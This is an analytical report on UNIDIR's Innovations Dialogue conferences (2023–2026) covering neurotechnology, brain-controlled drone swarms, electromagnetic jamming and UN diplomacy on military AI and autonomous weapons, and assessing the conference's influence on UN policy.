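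As in 2023, the day closed with a panel on regular dialogue. The 2023 panel covered dialogue among states, but the 2024 panellists wanted companies, scientists and civil society included from the start. They included one national diplomat, from Mexico, along with a UN disarmament official, an IBM researcher and the head of a quantum research centre in Africa. Cho recommends the Open Quantum Institute, which was created by the conference's co-host, GESDA, as a place for such a dialogue.

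### Neurotechnologies, 2025

The 2025 edition, held on 24 November, was about devices that read or alter the activity of the nervous system. It had 17 speakers and over 600 participants, in person and online, according to UNIDIR's conference report, *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026).

Most of the discussion concerned brain–computer interfaces, which turn nerve signals into measurements or commands. Some use electrodes on the skin, often in a headband or wristband. Others require surgery but receive a clearer signal. A passive interface monitors its wearer for signs such as tiredness, while an active one lets the wearer deliberately control something, such as an artificial arm. The day's programme, UNIDIR's *Neurotechnologies and their implications for international peace and security* (2025), lists a half-hour drone demonstration by Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab. People can already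 pilot a drone or a four-legged robot with a consumer device.

Military use of neurotechnology was still mostly laboratory research and limited testing. UNIDIR expects the first realistic uses in controlled settings: treating wounded soldiers, selecting recruits and adapting training to how hard a trainee's brain is working. If it reaches combat, special forces will probably have it first. Active interfaces that don't require surgery are still "slow, noisy and inaccurate" and can't decode complex thoughts. Researchers have decoded inner speech and inferred what a person has seen, but only in laboratories.

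Brain–computer interfaces also raised legal questions for the lawyers on the panels. The first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. UNIDIR argues that this duty covers brain–computer interfaces that play a part in attacks. Reviewers normally assume that a person forms an intention and the weapon carries it out. A device that stimulates the brain could help form that intention, which would make it harder to decide whether the soldier was responsible for a crime.

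Commanders can be criminally liable for failing to prevent their troops' crimes if they knew, or had reason to know, that crimes were likely. A commander with a live display of each soldier's stress and fatigue will find it harder to claim ignorance. But the readings may be wrong, and exhaustion doesn't show that someone is about to commit a crime, so a court would still have to decide how much warning the display gave.

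The hardest legal problem may be how to treat a captured soldier who has an implant. The law protects soldiers who surrender as long as they stop fighting. A prisoner can hand over a rifle but not an implant, and the captors may be unable to tell whether the prisoner can still use the implant to call in a strike. They may then treat every soldier with an implant as a permanent threat. UNIDIR suggests an off switch that the soldier controls and a reliable third party to confirm that the device is off. The switch is plausible, but it's hard to see who could check it in the minutes after a surrender, when the prisoner is in most danger.

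### AI and the brain-controlled drone swarm

The 2025 edition treated AI as part of neurotechnology. AI removes noise from brain signals and gets better at classifying them, and most of the military uses under discussion depend on it. UNIDIR also says that neurotechnology helps AI development by supplying rich data and connecting people more closely to AI systems. The evidence is stronger for AI's contribution to neurotechnology, because laboratories have already used AI to decode speech from brain activity.

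The clearest example of what this could mean for human control is an operator who directs a drone swarm through a brain–computer interface. In a simple version, sensors record the operator's brain activity. An AI model trained on earlier recordings then picks the command that best fits the signal, such as "left", "attack" or "stop", and the swarm's software works out what each drone should do.

The argument in favour is that a good interface could strengthen human control by easing what UNIDIR calls the "biological bottleneck". People can take in only so much information, and they are slow to pass on a decision by hand or voice. If drones fly at 20 metres a second and the operator needs five seconds to enter an order, the swarm travels 100 metres before it responds. If entering the order takes half a second, the swarm travels only 10 metres, and an operator who notices a school bus near the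 target has a better chance of stopping the attack. Without a faster link, an army may be tempted to let the software decide alone.

That depends on accurate decoding. If the software checked the operator's signal once a second and mistook other brain activity for "attack" once in every 1,000 checks, the swarm would receive between three and four false attack orders an hour. Requiring three matching readings in a row would reduce this to about one false order in 30 years, if the errors were independent. But each order would take two seconds longer, losing much of the speed that justified the interface. If the software recognised a real order in 90 per cent of checks, it would also miss 27 per cent of real orders at the first attempt. And the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever confused the software in one second is likely to still be there in the next.

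Even a brain–computer interface that decodes thoughts perfectly could act on a stray one. An operator deciding whether to attack has to think about attacking, and may then reject the idea. With a button, the decision and the order are separate, because the operator has to move a finger. UNIDIR warns that a brain–computer interface blurs the line between an intention to act and a background thought. It says it is unclear whether a command without any physical action would meet the requirement for human control that states have been debating in the talks on autonomous weapons.

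It is also unclear how much the operator has decided. An interface that can't decode complex thoughts can't carry a condition such as "attack only if the truck leaves the village", so the swarm's software has to fill in the details, perhaps including which truck. Some interfaces also stimulate the operator's brain when attention drops, or change how much information appears on the screen, so the machine would be influencing the judgement that is supposed to control it.

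Stopping the system safely is harder than switching off an ordinary control panel, because suddenly interrupting an implant might injure the operator's brain. After long use, the brain may also come to treat the device as part of the body, and the effects of then removing it are unknown. Brain activity varies with training, culture and circumstances, so a system that passes its tests with one group of soldiers may fail with another. UNIDIR wants independent oversight of the testing, particularly for systems from private companies.

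UNIDIR doesn't settle whether the interface would strengthen or weaken control overall. With the decoders of 2025, it seems much more likely to weaken control, at least for orders to attack. A false "attack" can kill someone, whereas a false "stop" may only waste an opportunity, though it could also be deadly in some situations, such as defence against an incoming missile. A cautious army could therefore let the operator halt the swarm by thought but require a physical action to begin an attack. This would keep most of the benefit of speed where speed protects people.

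### Proposals for governing neurotechnology

Governments and international bodies had already begun to regulate civilian neurotechnology. Chile added protection for brain activity to its constitution in 2021, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in the same month as the 2025 edition. These efforts didn't address military use. UNIDIR proposed that states build on them, particularly on guidelines being drafted for the UN Human Rights Council. Chile's experience also showed the risk of acting early, since critics complained that terms such as "mental integrity" were too vague for courts to apply.

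The other proposals included:

- an audit of whether existing disarmament treaties can deal with neurotechnology
- voluntary reports by states on research with potential military uses
- export controls on brain–computer interfaces, high-resolution neural sensors and AI models trained on brain data
- strict rules on how armed forces store and share that data
- more support for smaller states to take part in the discussions

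The audit is probably the easiest to start and would be useful. The biological and chemical weapons conventions cover hostile use of germs, toxins and toxic chemicals, including those that impair the mind, but not electrical devices. Voluntary reports would help less, because the states with the most advanced programmes have the most to hide. One problem for export controls, described in UNIDIR's own conference report, is that a consumer headset may be enough to fly a drone. Controls might work better for implants, which are harder to make and test.

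### The electromagnetic spectrum, 2026

The 2026 edition, on 11 November, was about disruption of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of waves that includes radio, microwaves and light. Armed forces use the spectrum to communicate, navigate, find targets by radar and control drones. UNIDIR's programme, *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), describes the spectrum as a growing area of strategic competition that arms control discussions have neglected.

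The simplest form of disruption is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out a signal with noise on the same frequency. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 100 times more strongly than the operator's signal. Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up. A jammer 20 kilometres from the receiver is a thousand times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger. Engineers can partly compensate by using directional antennas and switching frequencies.

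A drone that loses its link may hover, fly home or crash, depending on its design. Spoofing, in which the attacker imitates a satellite signal, can make a drone miscalculate its position. Soldiers can't simply transmit more strongly to overcome the noise. *Electromagnetic warfare on the current and future battlefield*, published by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), notes that transmissions can reveal a unit's position and expose it to attack.

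Civilians use the same satellites, so jamming near a war can deprive airliners and ships of their position. It can also disrupt mobile phone networks and power grids, many of which take the exact time from satellite signals. One of the five panels covered these knock-on effects, with an engineer, a Red Cross legal adviser and a senior official from the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Another brought together officials from the UN agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping. They were a sensible choice because their agencies hear about disruption from the people it affects, but those agencies have limited powers over armed forces. For example, the telecommunications agency's constitution lets states keep "entire freedom" over military radio installations, although it asks them to prevent harmful interference as far as possible.

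The 2026 programme doesn't mention AI. UNIDIR had connected AI to electronic warfare that March in a separate online briefing, *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026). Jamming cuts the link a person uses to control a drone. One remedy is to give the drone enough AI to find, select and attack a target on its own. UNIDIR therefore describes the development of lethal autonomous weapons systems as partly a response to jamming.

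Jamming is a serious problem for any rule that a person must approve each attack. The rule would be hardest to follow where jamming is heaviest, because an operator who lost contact with a drone would have to give up the attack. An army losing most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to refuse such a rule or break it.

Fibre-optic cable is another remedy for jamming. Better Ukrainian jamming led Russia to use many more drones controlled through such a cable in 2024 and 2025, according to the trade publication Airforce Technology. The cable unwinds behind the drone and carries video and commands as light, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them and a person can stay in control until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and each drone still needs a pilot. Armies that want to send hundreds of drones at once will still have a reason to prefer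 AI.

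## What part has the conference played in UN work on military AI?

The Innovations Dialogue has no formal role in any UN decision on military AI. States make those decisions at CCW meetings in Geneva and in the General Assembly in New York, and some have also endorsed declarations at summits outside the UN. The conference can affect the outcome only indirectly, if attending it or reading its output changes what people later write or vote for.

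| Forum | Subject | Who decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW meetings | Autonomous weapons | The treaty's 128 parties, by consensus | A new protocol to the treaty, or something weaker |
| General Assembly | Military AI in general | The UN's 193 member states, by vote if necessary | Resolutions, official reports and meetings |
| REAIM summits | Responsible military AI | Each government, by endorsing a text or not | Non-binding declarations |
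| Innovations Dialogue | A different technology most years | Nobody | Recordings and usually a summary |

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW talks began in 2014, five years before the first Innovations Dialogue. They also have their own source of technical advice. In 2023 the treaty's parties told the group of government experts that conducts the talks to bring in legal, military and technological expertise, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025). The experts were to work out elements of an "instrument" without "prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or something much weaker, so this wording let states keep working together while they disagreed about whether it should be legally binding.

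More than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW. The General Assembly, where all of them have a vote, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. It also held two days of open informal talks in May 2025.

In early September 2026 the CCW talks produced an agreed text. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that 128 countries had reached consensus on it under a Dutch chair. That is the total number of countries in the treaty, and consensus means only that none of them objected, so the figure does not measure how strongly they supported the text.

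When the parties met again in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to open negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November the parties instead gave experts two years to develop rules and left open whether these would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia also resisted binding rules.

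Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair, because developing an agreement goes further than listing elements for one, but the parties have now twice put off deciding on legal force, and any one of them will still be able to block a treaty in 2028.

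Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained at the meeting that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Nakamitsu had given much the same warning in her keynote at the first Innovations Dialogue, seven years earlier. Diplomats had clearly heard it by 2026, but disagreement between governments about whether they wanted rules held them up. A conference that explains technology can't do much to resolve that disagreement.

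### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Many military uses of AI fall outside the CCW talks because a person still gives the order. A decision-support system, for example, analyses data and may recommend a target, which an officer then approves or rejects. Whether the officer is in control in practice depends a lot on staffing and time. During the Iran war, Maven helped strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers were on duty at all times, each would have about 29 minutes per target, but if there were only two, each would have less than three.

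In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and risks of military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. It also called on states to help developing countries voluntarily by sharing good practice and lessons learned. The Secretary-General set out the replies in a 2025 report, A/80/78.

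A second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, set up an "informal exchange" on that report's conclusions, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. Marta Bo (2026) of the Asser Institute, an international law centre in The Hague, took part and welcomed the attention to decision-support systems, which she saw as broadening the debate. Campaigners for privacy and free expression were less happy. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) criticises the habit of treating armed forces as exempt from rules that apply to everyone else.

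*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. This is correct if one counts only meetings that the Assembly arranged for its members to compare positions. But UNIDIR, which is also part of the UN, had held large public conferences on military AI in 2022 and 2023. Their omission from an article in an arms control journal suggests that specialists don't regard the Innovations Dialogue as a discussion by the UN itself. That view has some merit, since most of the speakers don't represent a government.

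On 30 October 2026, 171 states supported a third resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The committee's drafts then go to the full Assembly.

Simon Cleobury said in 2023 that a working group under the Assembly was the most realistic option and would take a few years to start. His prediction has been roughly right so far. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), he and Tobias Vestner argue that the informal exchanges could grow into a single forum on military AI for all states. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

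The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the most important of those other initiatives. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted a third in February 2026. The Dutch government also launched a Global Commission of experts at the first summit, which met in Washington, Seoul, Stellenbosch and Abu Dhabi, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025). The Netherlands and South Korea then led the Assembly's resolutions, so the Assembly's work looks largely like an effort to bring the summits' agenda into the UN.

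### Where UNIDIR does its AI work now

UNIDIR last devoted an edition of the Innovations Dialogue to AI in June 2023, and now does most of its AI work outside the conference. UNIDIR and Microsoft run the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which brings together experts from companies, governments and research. UNIDIR also held a Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in 2025 and another in June 2026, the same month as the Assembly's informal exchange.

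These events attract the same kinds of people as the Dialogue. Digital Watch's record of a session moderated by UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina, *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, lists a Microsoft representative involved in RAISE, a Chinese researcher on AI and satellites, a Red Cross expert and an Indonesian naval commander.

Other parts of the work are closer to what government officials need day to day. UNIDIR published a road map for policy on military AI in July 2025 and held five regional consultations that year. Afina attended all five and wrote them up in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Regional meetings can reach officials who would not travel to Geneva for a one-day conference. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published in draft two years earlier, cover the technical, legal and political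 points for governments to consider when they want a written policy.

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines what lessons the UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace offer for talks on military AI, including on accountability and building confidence. The comparison is useful because the cyber talks are further along. States first agreed on voluntary norms, and by 2024 they had a directory of official contacts for governments to reach about an incident. A similar directory for military AI could help if, say, one country's drone crossed a border because of a software fault, and states could create it without agreeing on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

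In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports UNIDIR director Robin Geiss as saying that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to fund it. This is an achievement for a UN institute when those countries agree on little. No Chinese or Russian official sat on the Dialogue's 2023 panel about future talks, but both governments are now helping to fund a centre where such talks can be held.

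But the funding can also be a reason for caution. The United States and Russia both fund the centre and resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. They may support the centre partly because it can't impose anything on them. Researchers who depend on money from the countries with the most advanced weapons could also become too reluctant to criticise those weapons, although receiving funding from rival countries gives some protection.

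The centre planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October. The Associated Press called it the first international forum for the key players, overlooking the REAIM summits and UNIDIR's own conferences, and noted that Geiss was vague about what it would do. Plans for companies were more definite. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary guideline, and in October UNIDIR was still consulting arms makers, software developers, subcontractors and investors about it. Geiss argued that they should be involved because their design choices determine whether a system is reliable and can operate lawfully. A third project deals with armed groups, which Geiss said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations.

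These developments may have taken AI over from the Innovations Dialogue, whose editions since 2023 have been about quantum technologies, neurotechnologies and, in UNIDIR's 2026 programme, electromagnetic disruption. But this is an inference from the dates, and the Dialogue might have changed subject anyway. It was meant to do so each year, and two consecutive years on AI were the exception. The director's report for 2023 listed the Dialogue among three annual flagship events, and the other two, UNIDIR's conferences on cyber stability and outer space security, each had a permanent subject. When AI became important enough to need a conference every year, it made sense to give it a separate one and keep the Dialogue for newer topics.

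### How much influence the conference has had

The General Assembly requested the 2019 seminar, which shows that states wanted a discussion. According to UNIDIR's summary of that edition, the request was to "facilitate dialogue among relevant stakeholders", which a conference can do without changing any government's policy.

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on science and technology has 36 footnotes, 12 of which cite UNIDIR publications or papers by its researchers. One names the 2024 Innovations Dialogue, in support of a sentence on the threat that quantum computers pose to encryption.

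The citation in an official document shows that the Secretary-General's staff knew about the conference and considered it a respectable source, but it is weak evidence that the conference influenced them. They almost certainly did not learn of the danger from an event in November 2024. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and security agencies had been preparing for that for years.

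The same report is better evidence of UNIDIR's role in UN work on military AI than of the Dialogue's. Its section on AI and autonomy has four footnotes, all citing works that UNIDIR researchers wrote in 2024 on how states approach military AI, the data it needs, priorities for governing it, and national strategies. None of these works is a record of the conference.

On one topic, the report came before the conference. In July 2025 it linked jamming to the growing use of AI in drones, and the Innovations Dialogue took up electromagnetic disruption 16 months later. This timing doesn't show that the report led to the conference, since both were responding to the same wars. Similar caution is needed when the conference comes first.

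The conference's 2019 session on AI "beyond weapon systems" is the best example of it taking up a subject before the General Assembly did. UNIDIR pointed out then that nobody had held a sustained discussion of the subject, and five years later, in resolution 79/239, the Assembly asked for views on almost the same subject. UNIDIR deserves credit for seeing the gap early. In those five years, however, armies began to use AI for intelligence and targeting, ChatGPT made AI a subject for heads of government, and the first two REAIM summits took place. Any of these developments seems more likely to have led to the resolution than the 2019 session, which was a panel with two speakers.

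The senior officials who took part link the conference somewhat more strongly to UN work. Nakamitsu spoke at the 2019 and 2023 editions, and the office she heads organised the informal exchange of June 2026. The 2023 panel on a "regular institutional dialogue" about military AI included officials from the Netherlands and South Korea. Those two governments later led all three Assembly resolutions, the latest of which provides for a "structured dialogue".

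The similar wording hints that the conference had some influence, but both governments were already committed to the REAIM summits and had probably come to promote a plan they already had. The panel may still have helped them by letting them try out the idea beside an American official and in front of a large audience. That influence would be modest, and documents would show little evidence of it.

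The conference's influence is also hard to isolate because other bodies work on the same issues. UNIDIR researchers Afina and Paoli (2025) write in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to govern military AI are "mushrooming" at the international, regional and national levels. Within the UN, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters (2025), which is also UNIDIR's board of trustees, worked on a foresight exercise at the Secretary-General's request about how science and technology might threaten peace by 2045. Ideas could therefore pass from the conference to the Secretary-General through the board, or from the board to the conference, and an outsider would see only a shared interest in the topic.

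Government statements could show some of the conference's influence if delegates said where their ideas came from, but praise for UNIDIR tends to be too general to help. For instance, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) published a statement that calls the institute's role "indispensable" and mentions its research, advice, support for negotiations and promotion of dialogue. Promotion of dialogue includes the Innovations Dialogue, but also dozens of other meetings.

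Governments could also use attendance at any expert forum as a substitute for negotiation. After the CCW decision in November 2026, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, complained that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue". He was criticising governments, not UNIDIR. The risk seems small for the Innovations Dialogue, because it takes up only a day or so a year and the states that opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons did so openly in the CCW, without needing a conference as an excuse. The risk is greater for a permanent centre that five nuclear powers fund.

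If the conference has influenced UN work on AI, it most plausibly did so through UNIDIR's staff. The security and technology programme runs the Dialogue and also produced Afina's account of the regional consultations. Its staff spent the 2022 and 2023 editions with engineers, officers and lawyers they might not otherwise have met, and in 2024 UNIDIR researchers wrote the papers that the Secretary-General's report cites. Influence through staff would explain why UN documents cite UNIDIR often and the conference rarely. But researchers have many other ways to meet experts, so the papers might well have been much the same without the conference.

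Neurotechnology could be a clearer test of the conference's influence than AI. The Secretary-General's 2025 report grouped new technologies under seven headings, none of which was neurotechnology, and the Innovations Dialogue took up the subject four months later. If states begin to discuss brain–computer interfaces in disarmament meetings and cite that edition, there will be far fewer other explanations for their interest than there are for AI.
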